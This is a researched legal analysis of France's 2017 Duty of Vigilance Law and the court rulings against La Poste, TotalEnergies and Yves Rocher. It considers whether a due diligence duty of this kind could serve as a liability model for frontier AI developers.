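# Mandatory due diligence laws as a liability model for frontier AI risk

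## What is a mandatory due diligence law, and why consider one for frontier AI?

A mandatory due diligence law requires a company to identify the severe harms its activities may cause, act to prevent them, and report publicly on what it has done. The usual model is France's Duty of Vigilance Law of 27 March 2017, the first such law to combine a published plan with court orders and compensation. Under it, outsiders can ask a judge to make a company correct its plan, and people harmed by a breach can sue for damages.

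The French law's drafters had clothing factories in mind, but lawmakers could impose the same duty on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these companies must already publish safety plans, for example under California's SB 53, but these requirements mostly don't make them liable to victims. The question is whether a duty modeled on the French law would make AI development safer or only produce more documents.

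### Where the French law came from

In the spring of 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed nearly 1,200 people. Many of them sewed clothes for international brands that neither employed them nor owned the workshops. Three members of the French parliament responded by tabling a first bill that November, according to *New law on the duty of vigilance of parent companies* (DG Trésor, 2017), a note from the French Treasury. Campaign groups had been pressing for a duty of vigilance since 2012, according to *Rapport d'information sur l'évaluation de la loi du 27 mars 2017* (Dubost and Potier, 2022), the National Assembly's own evaluation of the law. Dominique Potier is not a neutral source, since he steered the bill through the Assembly as its rapporteur.

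The idea of due diligence was older than the bill. In 2011, the UN Human Rights Council had adopted its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which a company should identify its effects on human rights, prevent or reduce the harmful ones, and account for how it deals with them. The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which governments address to companies, describe much the same process and extend it to the environment. Neither text is legally binding. In a judgment on the oil company TotalEnergies, the Paris Court of Justice (2026) recounted this history and quoted Potier's explanation of what was new. He told the Assembly that, until then, companies had only a moral obligation, which depended on well-meaning managers, and a reporting duty that they could satisfy by explaining why they had not complied. He said the bill would turn the moral obligation into a legal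 one.

The French law took more than three years to pass. The Senate rejected the text twice before the Assembly adopted it on 21 February 2017. In *The French Law on Duty of Care*, Cossart, Chaplier and Beau de Lomenie (2018) write that the original proposal would have made companies prove their innocence, as its first backers wanted, and they blame business lobbying for the removal of that requirement. All three worked for organisations that campaigned for the law.

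### What a company has to do

The French Parliament's *LOI no 2017-399 du 27 mars 2017 relative au devoir de vigilance* (2017) covers companies that, at the end of two consecutive financial years, employ at least 5,000 people including those in their French subsidiaries, or at least 10,000 including those in their subsidiaries worldwide. *Eight Years of the Duty of Vigilance Law* (Gérard-Rodriguez, 2025) gives an estimate of about 280 companies covered in 2024.

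Each of these companies must write a vigilance plan. The plan has to contain reasonable measures to identify risks and to prevent serious harm to human rights and fundamental freedoms, to people's health and safety, and to the environment. It must cover the company's own activities and those of the companies it controls. It must also cover subcontractors and suppliers with whom the company has an "established commercial relationship", which in French law means a stable and regular one that both sides can expect to last. The statute lists five parts:

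1. a risk mapping that identifies, analyses and ranks the risks;
2. procedures for regularly assessing subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers in the light of that mapping;
3. appropriate actions to reduce risks or prevent serious harm;
4. an alert mechanism that collects reports of risks, which the company must set up in consultation with its trade unions;
5. a system for monitoring the measures and assessing whether they work.

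The order matters. If a company leaves a hazard off the risk mapping, it will probably plan no action against it and monitor nothing.

The company must publish the plan in its annual management report, along with an account of how it has carried the plan out. The statute also requires the company to implement the plan "effectively", which sets it apart from laws that only require disclosure. Cossart and colleagues compare it with two such laws, the supply-chain clause of the UK's Modern Slavery Act and the conflict-minerals provision of the US Dodd-Frank Act, which rely on investors and customers to react to what companies disclose. The three are campaigners, so it is unsurprising that they call this the least effective approach, but the laws do differ in legal effect. A company that reports under the UK and US rules incurs no civil liability under them if harm follows.

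Much of the French law is open-ended. Parliament did not define "reasonable" measures, "serious" harm or "appropriate" actions. It allowed the government to add detail by decree, but Gérard-Rodriguez notes that the government had not done so by mid-2025.

### How outsiders enforce the duty

Anyone who wants a court to correct a company's plan first sends the company a formal notice, which gives it three months to comply. Judges can throw out a claim if the claimant sent no proper notice, according to Morgan Lewis' *The First French Court Rulings on the Duty of Vigilance* (2024), a law firm's summary. If the company still falls short after three months, any person with a legal interest can ask a judge for an injunction ordering it to comply. Dubost and Potier include trade unions in this group, as well as associations whose statutes cover the issue. The judge may attach a penalty that grows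 with each day of delay. Since December 2021, a single court in Paris has heard all these cases. The claimant has to show only that the plan is incomplete, not that anyone has suffered harm.

Compensation, by contrast, requires an injury. A company that breaches its vigilance obligations must compensate for the harm that compliance would have avoided. The injured person has to prove the breach, the harm and a causal link between the two. The court can also order the company to publish the judgment at its own expense. The company is liable for its own lack of vigilance. Opponents of the bill had objected that a parent company would pay for wrongs its suppliers committed. The Constitutional Council, which reviews whether French statutes comply with the constitution, rejected the objection because, as DG Trésor explains, the law relies on ordinary liability rules and creates no liability for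 the acts of others.

Claimants have mostly sought injunctions. By February 2022, the justice ministry knew of six formal notices, four injunction cases that resulted from them, and only one action for damages. By the end of 2024, the public count had risen to 30 notices and 13 lawsuits, with injunction and damages cases combined.

### No fines and no regulator

Parliament had wanted a third sanction, which would have let a judge fine a company up to €10 million for failing in its duty and up to €30 million if the failure caused harm. More than a hundred of its members referred the bill to the Constitutional Council, which struck out the fines on 23 March 2017, four days before the law was promulgated.

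A fine is a punishment, and under the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 the state may punish only offences that the law defines clearly. The Council found expressions such as "reasonable vigilance measures", and the sweeping reference to human rights, too vague to support a fine, but it accepted them for civil liability, which in France has always rested on very general principles. Judges kept the power to impose a daily penalty, since it enforces a specific court order and does not punish the original breach. The Council also dismissed the complaint that publishing a plan would force companies to reveal trade secrets and so infringe their freedom to do business. AI developers would probably raise the same complaint.

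No regulator supervises the plans either, and no public authority reads them as they are published. Campaign groups have compiled their own list of the companies the law covers because the state doesn't publish one. Dubost and Potier found that the administration knew too little about how companies were applying the law, and proposed an authority to monitor companies and perhaps sanction them, alongside the courts. The article in force in June 2026 still left enforcement to claimants and judges. However, a 2021 act allows public buyers to exclude from tenders a company that has failed to draw up a required plan.

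### Liability in plain words

Suppose a landlord lets a flat with a gas boiler. The boiler leaks carbon monoxide and the tenant ends up in hospital.

*Civil liability* means the tenant can sue the landlord for the hospital bill and lost wages. A fine would go to the state, not the tenant. Under *negligence*, the tenant wins only by showing that the landlord failed to take reasonable care, for example by skipping the yearly service. Under *strict liability*, the landlord pays even if a competent engineer serviced the boiler the week before.

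French lawyers make a related distinction between two kinds of duty. Under an *obligation of means*, the landlord must take reasonable steps, so a landlord who has the boiler properly serviced has met the duty even if it leaks. Under an *obligation of result*, the landlord must provide a flat without leaks and breaches the duty if there is even one.

Finally, suppose a housing statute requires the yearly service. If only a city inspector can enforce it, the tenant has no claim under the statute itself. A *private right of action* would let the tenant sue under the statute.

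A due diligence law would also require the landlord of a large estate to inspect the buildings, list what could seriously hurt someone, rank the dangers, decide what to do about them, post the list in the hall and then act on it. If the list left out the boilers, the tenants could go to court before anyone fell ill.

In these terms, the Duty of Vigilance Law is a negligence regime centred on a written plan. It imposes an obligation of means rather than strict liability, so a company that took reasonable measures is not liable merely because harm followed. The injured person bears the burden of proof. The private right of action is broad, particularly for injunctions. A Swiss proposal from the same period would have kept most of this design but shifted the burden of proof to the company.

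### Why anyone would apply it to AI

The argument for applying due diligence laws to frontier AI begins with the fact that developers know more about their systems than officials do. A developer has the results of its own tests, knows which safeguards failed in them, and decides how and when to release a model. Officials who tried to write the safety measures themselves would have less information. A due diligence law instead requires the company, which is best placed to find hazards, to search for them. This duty also weakens a defence available in ordinary negligence cases, that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Without the duty, a company that never looked for a danger can make that argument more easily than one that looked and found it.

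A due diligence law also suits a fast-changing technology. A rule that prescribes a particular test or safeguard may be out of date within a year or two, whereas a duty to take reasonable measures changes with the state of the art. Dubost and Potier defend the broad scope of the French text on similar grounds, arguing that it lets the law adapt to any risk to third parties. But under the 2017 decision, at least in France, a legislature that also wants punitive fines has to say much more precisely what it is punishing.

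Someone harmed by an AI system cannot see inside the company that developed it, so they would struggle to show what a careful developer would have done and where this one fell short. A published plan gives the victim and the judge something to compare with the company's conduct, but it may not be enough. Sherpa and CCFD–Terre Solidaire, two French groups that track compliance with the law, have asked for a right to information that companies hold and for a reversed burden of proof, which suggests that the published plans don't tell victims all they need to know.

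An injunction is also useful when the feared harm is catastrophic, because damages may come too late or exceed what the developer could pay. But in practice it has been slow. The claimants in the TotalEnergies case sent their formal notice in June 2019 and obtained a judgment in June 2026, after years of argument over which court should hear the case and who could bring it. In those seven years, a frontier AI developer would have replaced the disputed model several times.

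Parts of the French law would also need to change. Its thresholds are based on headcount, which is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and Dubost and Potier already criticise them for missing companies in risky lines of business. The law mentions suppliers and subcontractors but not customers, while much of the harm from an AI model may come from its users.

Beyond these drafting problems, the central doubt is that the company writes the standard by which a court will judge it. The developer decides which risks to rank highly, which measures count as appropriate, and which indicators will show that they work. A detailed and ambitious plan gives claimants more promises to hold the company to, so a cautious legal department will prefer a vague one. Judges have limited power to correct this, because the Paris Court of Justice held in 2026 that the statute does not let them impose specific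 measures in the company's place.

Supporters of the model can answer that Parliament, not the company, chose the words "reasonable" and "effectively", so a developer that ignores an obvious hazard breaches the law even if it keeps every promise in its plan. That answer works well for a garment factory, where a judge can consult building codes and labour conventions to decide what care is reasonable. A judge has much less to consult for frontier AI, and the developers hold much of the relevant expertise.

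## What have courts required companies to put in their plans?

For more than six years after the French law passed, no court ruled on the content of a vigilance plan, while judges were still deciding who could sue, in which court, and what kind of letter they had to send first. In December 2023, judges ordered the postal company La Poste to redo most of its plan. In June 2026, they ordered TotalEnergies to add to its plan the emissions from the oil and gas its customers burn. Both times, the judges read the plan critically but let the company choose its own preventive measures.

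### Years lost to procedure

The earliest judgments concerned two linked oil projects, the Tilenga oil field development in Uganda and EACOP, a 1,147-kilometre pipeline from Uganda to the Tanzanian coast. Six French and Ugandan organisations sent TotalEnergies a formal notice on 24 June 2019 and filed two parallel suits that October. The claimants in one suit eventually asked for a halt to the works and for food deliveries to people who could no longer farm their land. They used summary proceedings, a fast track in French courts for urgent matters.

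The case against TotalEnergies moved slowly, as the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (Paris Court of Justice) recounts in its *Jugement rendu en état de référé* (2023). TotalEnergies objected that the case belonged in a commercial court, and both a judge in Nanterre and the appeal court in Versailles agreed. In December 2021 the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, held that claimants who are not traders may choose between the civil and commercial courts. A week later Parliament gave all vigilance cases to the Paris court, so the case had to move again. A Paris judge then told the parties to meet a mediator, but only TotalEnergies agreed to mediate.

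In February 2023 the Paris court dismissed both suits without examining the plan. It found that the claims had become substantially different from those in the 2019 notice, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Total's Tilenga and EACOP Projects* (2023), which also reports the claimants' complaint that the judges had avoided the issue. The claimants said they had only made their original claims more precise in light of new evidence. By then TotalEnergies had replaced the disputed plan three times. The claimants argued that the duty of vigilance is continuous, and that requiring a new notice for every annual plan would severely weaken the law, since each notice brings another three-month wait. Their concern is reasonable, because under that requirement a company could keep escaping judgment by publishing its next plan on time.

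Judges dismissed three more cases before trial. One was the climate case against TotalEnergies. Morgan Lewis' *First appeal decisions on the admissibility of actions* (2024) describes the other two: a suit against the electricity company EDF over the rights of indigenous people near a planned wind farm in Mexico, and one against Vigie Groupe, formerly Suez, over contaminated drinking water in Chile. In March 2024, Morgan Lewis knew of only one claim, against La Poste, that a court had declared admissible.

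On 18 June 2024, a new chamber for "emerging litigation" at the Paris appeal court revived the TotalEnergies and EDF cases, according to Piel's *France* (2024), a legal news report. The court eased the rules by not requiring the summons to match the formal notice in every respect, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *La judiciarisation de la RSE se poursuit en France* (2024) explains, but it was stricter about who could sue. In the climate case, it kept four associations and the City of Paris as claimants but excluded eleven other municipalities and a region. No judge has ruled on what happened to the water in the Chilean case, which failed because the claimants had sued the wrong company in the group, according to Notre Affaire à Tous' *Cour d'appel de Paris, 18 juin 2024* (2026), a case note by a campaign group that is itself suing TotalEnergies.

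| Case | First formal notice | Lawsuit | First ruling on the plan's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| TotalEnergies (Uganda) | 24 June 2019 | 29 October 2019 | None; dismissed after 3 years and 8 months |
| La Poste | 9 July 2020 | 22 December 2021 | 5 December 2023, after 3 years and 5 months |
| TotalEnergies (climate) | 19 June 2019 | 28 January 2020 | 25 June 2026, after 7 years |

No official tally of cases seems to exist. At least seven suits have reached the courts, not counting damages claims such as the one against the cosmetics company Yves Rocher. Judges dismissed the two suits over Uganda and the one against Vigie Groupe without examining a plan. They have ruled on the merits in the suits against La Poste and against TotalEnergies over the climate, although part of the climate case remains open. The EDF case and a suit against the missile maker MBDA appear to be pending. There are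 certainly more, since the public count had reached 13 lawsuits, including damages claims, by the end of 2024.

### What was wrong with La Poste's plan

La Poste belongs to the French state and a public financial institution, and its group employs more than 230,000 people. SUD PTT, a postal workers' union, sent La Poste three formal notices between July 2020 and May 2021. Among other things, the union complained that subcontractors of La Poste's parcel subsidiaries used undeclared labour. La Poste replied that its plan already complied with the law.

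The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris ordered La Poste to redo four of the five parts of its plan in its *Jugement rendu le 05 Décembre 2023* (2023), even though the plan had some content under each of the statute's five headings. The Cour d'appel de Paris confirmed all four orders in its *Arrêt du 17 juin 2025* (2025).

**La Poste's risk mapping was too general.** The company used a table of broad categories. Under discrimination, for example, it listed gender, age, health, disability, sexual orientation, origin and beliefs, which would fit almost any employer. It then rated whole fields at once, describing the risk of serious harm to human rights, for instance, as "minor" in France and broadly under control abroad. A reader could not tell which parts of the business created the danger, or where it was worst.

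La Poste had also rated its risks by what remained after its existing precautions, which risk managers call net risk. The trial judges found that this made every risk rate as low, so no priorities emerged. It also made the plan circular, because the company had counted its measures as effective before describing them. A frontier AI developer that published only the risk remaining after its safeguards could face the same objection.

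The appeal judges said that a risk mapping must cover actual as well as potential risks, and must identify, analyse and rank them, with severity as the decisive criterion. The company must show the most severe risks separately from its measures to address them, and can do so briefly if it is precise.

They also said that the law does not require a company to publish every risk or to consult its stakeholders while it draws up the mapping, although the statute encourages companies to involve stakeholders in the plan as a whole. The trial judges had already allowed companies to keep a more detailed mapping, with figures for each operating unit, confidential as long as the published version precisely identifies the risks that the business creates for people and the environment.

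Judges refused to make La Poste publish a list of its suppliers because there could be thousands of suppliers, the names would change, and the union had not shown why it needed the list to judge the plan. They also noted that trade-secret law can protect such lists. An AI developer could use this reasoning to withhold sensitive technical details, but not to justify a vague public account of what its models might do.

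**La Poste's checks on subcontractors did not follow from its risk mapping.** The checks had three stages: a questionnaire for suppliers, an outside assessor's review of their documents, and visits to some sites. The trial judges accepted that these tools might work well, but nobody could tell whether La Poste had aimed them at the worst risks. For example, inspectors checked drivers' licences and alcohol levels, although La Poste had listed no road-safety risk. It had not listed illegal work either, which the appeal judges found from the case file to be a prominent risk.

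**La Poste had not developed its alert mechanism with the unions, as the statute requires.** It had invited union representatives to annual meetings and shown them slides about a system that already existed. It produced no minutes of the meetings, so the judges could not tell whether anyone had discussed the system. The appeal judges held that the company has to share information and exchange proposals with the unions before the design is finished, not just ask for comments afterward, and has to be able to prove that it did.

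La Poste's report on how it had carried out its plan gave figures for sick leave, workplace accidents, women in management, energy use, electric vehicles, and supplier self-assessments and audits. It ended with the company's good marks from ratings agencies. The appeal judges found that La Poste had chosen these indicators itself and had not explained whether its vigilance measures were in place or what effect they had.

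A company can't show that its audits have made anyone safer just by reporting how many there were. It also has to report what the auditors found, what it changed as a result and whether the danger fell. Similarly, an AI developer that published the number of safety tests it had run, but not their results, would not show that anyone was safer.

### What the judges refused to order

The union had also asked for specific measures against undeclared labour, unsafe subcontracting, stress and harassment, including a clause that would automatically end the contract of any subcontractor caught using illegal labour. The trial judges agreed that La Poste's existing measures were not "appropriate" under the statute, because the company had not tied them to properly identified risks. But they refused to dictate new ones. In their view, the statute lets a judge make a company comply with its obligations,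 including planning appropriate actions, but not choose those actions.

The judges also gave a practical reason. According to a press report that the union itself had filed, some undocumented workers had kept working at the same site after their employer lost its contract. Ending contracts immediately might therefore protect workers less well than warnings and penalties would. The judges said this was a strategic question for the company and its stakeholders to settle, and that it went far beyond the court's role.

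The judges also refused to order La Poste to carry out its existing measures properly. Some of the measures the union wanted carried out weren't in the plan, and La Poste had reported too little about the others for the judges to find that it had failed to carry them out. La Poste therefore benefited here from the thin reporting that the judges condemned elsewhere in the ruling.

The judges also did not impose a penalty for delay on La Poste, although the union had asked for €50,000 a day. They saw no need for one at that stage, noting that the company revised its plan every year and that the 2021 version was a clear improvement on the one before.

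The appeal judges did not review any of these refusals, because La Poste challenged only the four orders against it and the union did not ask them to revisit the claims it had lost. The judges confirmed every part of the ruling that was before them, but in a press release the same day, La Poste (2025) described the outcome as a partial confirmation and said they had substantially corrected the first ruling. The company also said it had already carried out some of the orders.

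### Why customers' emissions belong in TotalEnergies' plan

La Poste's critics wanted familiar risks described properly, whereas the parties in the TotalEnergies case disagreed about whether climate risk belonged in the plan at all. TotalEnergies published its first vigilance plan in March 2018. That October, associations and local authorities complained that it left out the climate. The company's next plan partly addressed the subject, before anyone had sent a formal notice.

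That plan covered emissions from the group's own operations (Scope 1) and from the electricity it buys (Scope 2). It left out all other indirect emissions (Scope 3), above all those from customers burning the group's oil and gas. In *Judgment delivered on 25 June 2026* (2026), the Paris Court of Justice had to decide whether the law allowed this omission.

The judges held that the law covers climate change, although TotalEnergies and the public prosecutor thought it did not. TotalEnergies had argued that climate change is a global problem with many causes that no single company can control. The judges found in the parliamentary record that lawmakers had meant "environment" broadly, and they pointed to the OECD guidelines, which list greenhouse gases among companies' environmental impacts. They added that a company has to take reasonable steps against the part of global warming to which it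 contributes, but does not have to answer for all the warming since the Industrial Revolution.

Customers were harder to address because the statute does not mention them and TotalEnergies said it had no control over them. The judges relied instead on the statute's coverage of serious harm "resulting from" the company's own activities, which in ordinary language means harm that is a consequence of those activities. They therefore asked how strong the causal link was between producing oil and gas and the emissions from burning them.

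The judges found a very strong link between extracting oil and burning it. Companies extract oil so that someone will use it, and the judges said that putting a barrel on the market "inevitably" leads to its combustion, wherever and whenever that happens. They quoted the UK Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Finch*, a case about planning permission for an oil site. That court had reasoned that operators control the emissions from burning their oil, because nobody can burn it unless they extract it.

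The Paris judges also relied on TotalEnergies' own statements. The company had published figures for its Scope 3 emissions since 2016, so it could measure them. It acknowledged that it could influence them, notably through its investments and the mix of energy it sells. The judges concluded that these emissions result from the group's own activities and belong in its risk mapping.

TotalEnergies had mapped only about 9% of its emissions in its plan, based on its 2024 figures. The plan covered the 34 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the company's own operations and purchased electricity. It left out Scope 3 emissions, which the company estimated at 342 million tonnes and expected to grow to around 400 million by 2030. The plan's promise of carbon neutrality by 2050 also applied only to the emissions it had mapped, so the company could have kept that promise without cutting the rest.

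How far this reasoning extends to other products depends on whether the test is foreseeability or inevitability. The law firm Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) describes the emissions as coming from the "foreseeable" combustion of the company's products. Marta Torre-Schaub's *Corporate Duty of Vigilance in Climate Litigation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) also treats foreseeable risk as the test. But the judges used a stronger word, "inevitably", and the court's press release, *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, 2026), refers to an "inherent" link between production and combustion. Almost all fuel is burnt, whereas many other products, including AI models, cause serious harm only when some customers use them in certain ways. The judgment does not settle whether a company must map that kind of harm.

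### A complete plan, but not a chosen target

Besides a fuller risk mapping, the claimants asked the judges to put TotalEnergies on a path consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Under their main proposal, the company would have had to cut its production, or the emissions linked to it, by 25% for gas and 37% for oil between 2010 and 2030. It would also have had to stop new oil and gas projects on which it had not yet taken a final investment decision.

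In paragraphs 215 to 220 of the ruling, the judges refused on the same ground as in La Poste: Parliament left the choice of measures to the company, so the court could not set TotalEnergies an emissions target. They called the 1.5°C limit an important benchmark, but noted that states, not companies, had agreed on it in the Paris Agreement.

The judges did say, however, that courts must check whether the plan contains reasonable and concrete measures consistent with the risk mapping, and whether the company carries them out. TotalEnergies had argued that a court could check only whether the plan was complete. In the judges' view, a company that mapped a grave risk but responded only with a statement of good intentions would still be in breach. A court could send the plan back for the company to add what was missing, but could not write that part itself.

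The court gave TotalEnergies six months from service of the judgment to add its Scope 3 emissions, and measures to address them, to the plan. It attached no penalty, although the claimants had requested a daily penalty of 0.01% of the company's average annual turnover. It postponed any review of how the company carries out its measures until the plan is complete, and scheduled the next hearing for 21 January 2027.

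The judges also put off a separate claim under Article 1252 of the Civil Code, which may matter more in the end. That article lets a court order "reasonable measures" to prevent or stop ecological damage without going through a vigilance plan. The claimants used it to ask for the same production and emissions cuts. TotalEnergies says the article applies only where a company has committed a fault, and that the cuts are beyond the court's powers in any case. The judges said they could not decide the claim until they knew what the company would put in its new plan. If they accept the claim, claimants could obtain through the Civil Code what the vigilance law does not allow, but only for ecological damage.

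TotalEnergies announced an appeal on 27 July 2026. Debevoise notes that the appeal does not suspend the order, because the judges made it enforceable at once. The deadline is late December 2026 at the earliest. As of late August, the appeal judges had not ruled.

### Do courts test substance, or only order better documents?

Law firms that advise companies tend to say that courts now test the substance of plans. Gide's *First judgment on the merits based on the French "duty of vigilance"* predicts that judges will scrutinise the content of plans as well as their form, and Linklaters' *French Duty of Vigilance Law* describes stricter demands for precision and for ranking risks by seriousness. These firms sell compliance advice, so they have some reason to overstate the danger, but the rulings on risk mapping support them. La Poste had filled in every heading, but the judges still found that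 it had missed a prominent risk. TotalEnergies had published its Scope 3 emissions figures elsewhere in the same annual document, but the judges still required it to treat those emissions as a risk and plan measures against them.

On the opposite reading, both companies merely have to publish a better document. Neither has had to pay damages or a daily penalty in these cases, or stop any activity. The judges in La Poste declined to order the company to carry out its measures, and those in the climate case have not yet considered how TotalEnergies carries out its own. Torre-Schaub takes a middle position. She thinks the judges expanded what the law covers but were cautious about what they ordered.

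On present evidence, the sceptics are right about the orders but underrate the risk mapping. Once TotalEnergies lists 342 million tonnes of emissions as a serious risk, it has to say what it will do about them, and claimants can attack a weak answer. A danger that the company itself has ranked near the top is also harder to dismiss. But this is still a long way from a change in what the company produces.

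The hearing in January 2027 begins the next stage. If TotalEnergies added the missing emissions but proposed little more than a campaign to encourage customers to save energy, the judges would have to decide whether that was a concrete measure suited to the risk. If they said no, they could order the company to try again, but each attempt could bring further argument and another appeal. In La Poste, the appeal ruling came almost five years after the first notice, and by then the company had published three newer plans.

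## When has a company had to pay damages for a defective plan?

As far as is known, a company has had to pay damages for a defective plan only once. On 12 March 2026, the Paris court held the parent company of the Yves Rocher cosmetics group liable because it had left its own subsidiaries out of its vigilance plans. One subsidiary had dismissed workers in Turkey for joining a union. Of the 81 former employees who sued, six won €8,000 each. Linklaters' *Landmark French ruling finds cosmetics company liable for failing in its duty* lists two earlier rulings on the merits under the law. One imposed the injunction against La Poste, and the other dismissed a claim against the state-owned railway operator.

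### The dismissals in Turkey

In 2012 the parent company bought 51% of two Turkish companies that made and sold Flormar cosmetics, according to the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris's *Jugement rendu le 12 Mars 2026* (2026). The founder's two sons kept the other 49% and ran the business day to day.

In January 2018 the union Petrol-İş began recruiting at the factory in Gebze, near Istanbul. By early April, 157 of the 379 workers had joined and the union had won official recognition, which the subsidiary challenged in court. The subsidiary had dismissed a first group of twelve workers on 23 March, and by September the total was about 132 union members. The Turkish labour inspectorate had reported in June that the dismissed workers were victims of union repression.

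The parent company commissioned an audit in July 2018, took direct charge of the Turkish companies and opened negotiations. On 8 March 2019 the subsidiary signed a settlement with 126 of the dismissed workers. It kept dismissing union members until at least July of that year.

Petrol-İş and two French associations, Sherpa and ActionAid France, sent the parent company a formal notice in April 2020. The company filed its plans for 2017 and 2018 at the court registry that June, and replied in July that it had now made them public. The three organisations sued in March 2022 together with 34 former employees, and 47 more joined in May 2023. They initially sought both an injunction and damages, but dropped the request for an injunction after the group sold the Turkish companies in 2024. Selling a subsidiary can therefore make an injunction pointless without ending a claim for harm already done.

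### Why French law applied to harm in Turkey

Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, courts normally apply the law of the country where the harm occurred. Yves Rocher argued that this meant Turkish law, which would have defeated the employees' claims because it gave them only two years to sue.

The regulation has an exception for what French lawyers call a *loi de police*, a rule so important to a state's public interests that its courts apply it whatever law would otherwise govern the case. The judges found that the Duty of Vigilance Law was such a rule. Parliament had written it after Rana Plaza to give victims abroad a remedy, and Potier had told the Assembly in 2015 that courts could treat it as a *loi de police*. The Constitutional Council had also accepted in 2017 that a company could be liable for harm outside France.

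Yves Rocher pointed out that the EU was about to remove a similar rule from the CSDDD, its 2024 due diligence directive. The judges answered that member states could keep their own liability rules even if the EU dropped the common one.

French law allows five years to sue. Five of the claimants lost their jobs on 23 March 2018 and joined the case in May 2023, almost two months too late if the period ran from their dismissal. The judges counted from June 2020 instead, because until then the workers could not have read the plans and discovered what was missing. A company that publishes its plan late therefore remains open to claims for longer. The formal notice had not mentioned sex discrimination or psychological harm, but this did not matter because, as Wolters Kluwer's *(Beyond) cosmetic compliance?* explains, only a claimant who wants an injunction has to send a notice first.

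The French law covers what French companies do abroad, but it does not cover a foreign company, such as a Californian AI developer, just because its products harm people in France. If California adopted a law of the same design, people harmed in other countries might be able to sue the developer in California.

### Most of the workers had already settled

Before considering the plans, the judges dismissed the claims of 72 of the 81 employees because these 72 had signed the 2019 settlement. In signing, they stated that they had received everything they were owed and gave up all further claims connected with their employment. The parent company had not signed it, but French case law lets a third party rely on a claimant's waiver.

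The workers argued that they had settled with their employer over their jobs, and that the parent company's own failings were a separate matter. The judges replied that the workers had not proved any harm beyond what the subsidiary had already compensated.

In *The Promise and the Limits of the Yves Rocher Judgement* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Pınar Kara, a business and human rights lawyer, calls this the most controversial part of the ruling. The employer's duties came from Turkish labour law and the parent company's from a French statute, so she thinks the judges merged two different liabilities. Her argument is more convincing than theirs on moral damage, the French term for non-financial harm, because the settlement lists pay, notice, holidays and bonuses, but no sum for the violation of the workers' union rights.

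She also warns that people who need money will settle rather than wait years for a French court. That seems to have happened here. In a press release that World March of Women (2026) republished, the claimants say the workers settled after more than 300 days on strike outside the factory. One of them testified, "We were forced to accept the agreement because we were hungry."

### Fault: a risk mapping without subsidiaries

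The nine remaining employees had to prove fault, harm and causation.

The fault was in the risk mapping in Yves Rocher's 2017 plan, which scored suppliers on the environment, health, safety, human rights and fundamental freedoms but did not analyse risks in the company's own subsidiaries. The 2018 plan, written in 2019 after the mass dismissals, had the same gap. It promised to extend the work to the group's brands, including Flormar, by 2021, but only for risks in what they bought.

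The company replied that the law does not require it to cover every risk at once. It said it had started with suppliers because it knew least about them and had rated their risks highest, and had begun adding its own activities in 2019. The judges agreed that a company has only an obligation of means and may deal with the gravest risks first. But it has to show how it chose those risks. According to Clifford Chance's *French court awards first-ever damages under the French Duty of Vigilance Law*, the judges found that Yves Rocher had described its method in too little detail to show how it had identified its priorities.

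An audit firm that Yves Rocher hired in June 2020 had reached much the same conclusion. The auditors noted that the company had focused on its supply chain because it thought its own operations were less risky, and they cited the conflict in Turkey as a reason to doubt this.

As in La Poste, the judges treated the risk mapping as the basis for the rest of the plan. They held that neither the code of conduct the company sent to its Turkish staff in 2017 nor anything it did after the dismissals could make up for the gap. *The Yves Rocher Judgment* (Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen) concludes that the fault arises when the company draws up the plan, and that later corrections do not remove it. An AI developer that assessed how customers might misuse its models, but not how its own staff used them, would have a similar gap in its risk mapping.

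### Harm: what the workers could prove

The employees described their dismissals in written statements. One woman said a manager had offered to promote her if she left the union. A man said the company dismissed him a week after he handed out union leaflets, and told him business was slow.

The judges accepted that the workers had lost their jobs because of the union, since the Turkish inspectorate's report and the audit that Yves Rocher had ordered in July 2018 both supported these statements. The auditors had described how Turkish companies kept unions out by using informers, dismissing members and moving staff between companies so that a union would not reach the threshold for recognition.

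The same workers also complained of unsafe work and discrimination against women, but they had no inspector's report or audit to support these claims, and the judges rejected them. In their press release, the claimants attributed the rejection to the burden of proof. The workers won only on issues that a public official or the company's own auditor had already investigated.

Three of the nine received nothing. One had won a case in Turkey and could not show any further harm. The other two had given the court copies of their identity cards but no account of how they had lost their jobs.

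### Causation: would a better plan have saved their jobs?

In its 2017 review of the law, the Constitutional Council said that a company would be liable only if its failures had directly caused the damage. Yves Rocher argued that they had not, because local managers had decided on the dismissals and hidden them from the parent company. At most, the company said, a better plan might have given the workers some chance of avoiding the harm, and they had offered no basis for estimating that chance. French courts can compensate for a *loss of chance*. If a proper plan would have given a worker a one-in-four chance of keeping the job, the worker would receive damages equal to a quarter of the loss.

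The judges looked first at what the parent company knew. Before the parent bought the Turkish companies in 2012, the consultancy Mercer had warned it that Turkish employers tended to resist unions, and had named Petrol-İş as the union likely to negotiate at the factory. The International Labour Organization had published detailed reports on attacks on union rights in Turkey. Emails from early April 2018 showed that the parent company knew of the union's arrival and of the subsidiary's action against it. In those emails, the managers worried that labour costs might rise by 40% within one to three years. The judges did not believe that local managers had concealed the facts.

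The judges then asked whether the parent company could have done anything. In its defence, the company had claimed that it reacted at once, with an action plan in June 2018 and a change of management. The judges took this as an admission that it had "the power and the means to intervene". They concluded that it would have avoided the harm if it had taken the risk into account, and they ordered full compensation. Their reasoning on causation doesn't mention loss of chance or return to the Constitutional Council's words about a direct link, which they had quoted earlier when deciding whether French law applied.

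Bright and colleagues report that legal scholars have heavily criticised this reasoning. Critics say the judges inferred from the company's failure to identify a serious risk that it could have prevented the harm, which comes close to presuming causation whenever a plan is defective. They also object to treating steps taken after the harm as proof of what the company could have done before it.

The best reply is that the statute covers the harm that compliance would have avoided, and compliance requires acting on risks as well as listing them. The right comparison is therefore with a parent company that identified the danger and then used its majority stake to stop it. Kara reads the ruling this way, as a test of whether the harm was preventable. A stricter test, requiring the parent company to have taken part in the dismissals itself, would defeat most claims about subsidiaries, because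 local managers usually make such decisions.

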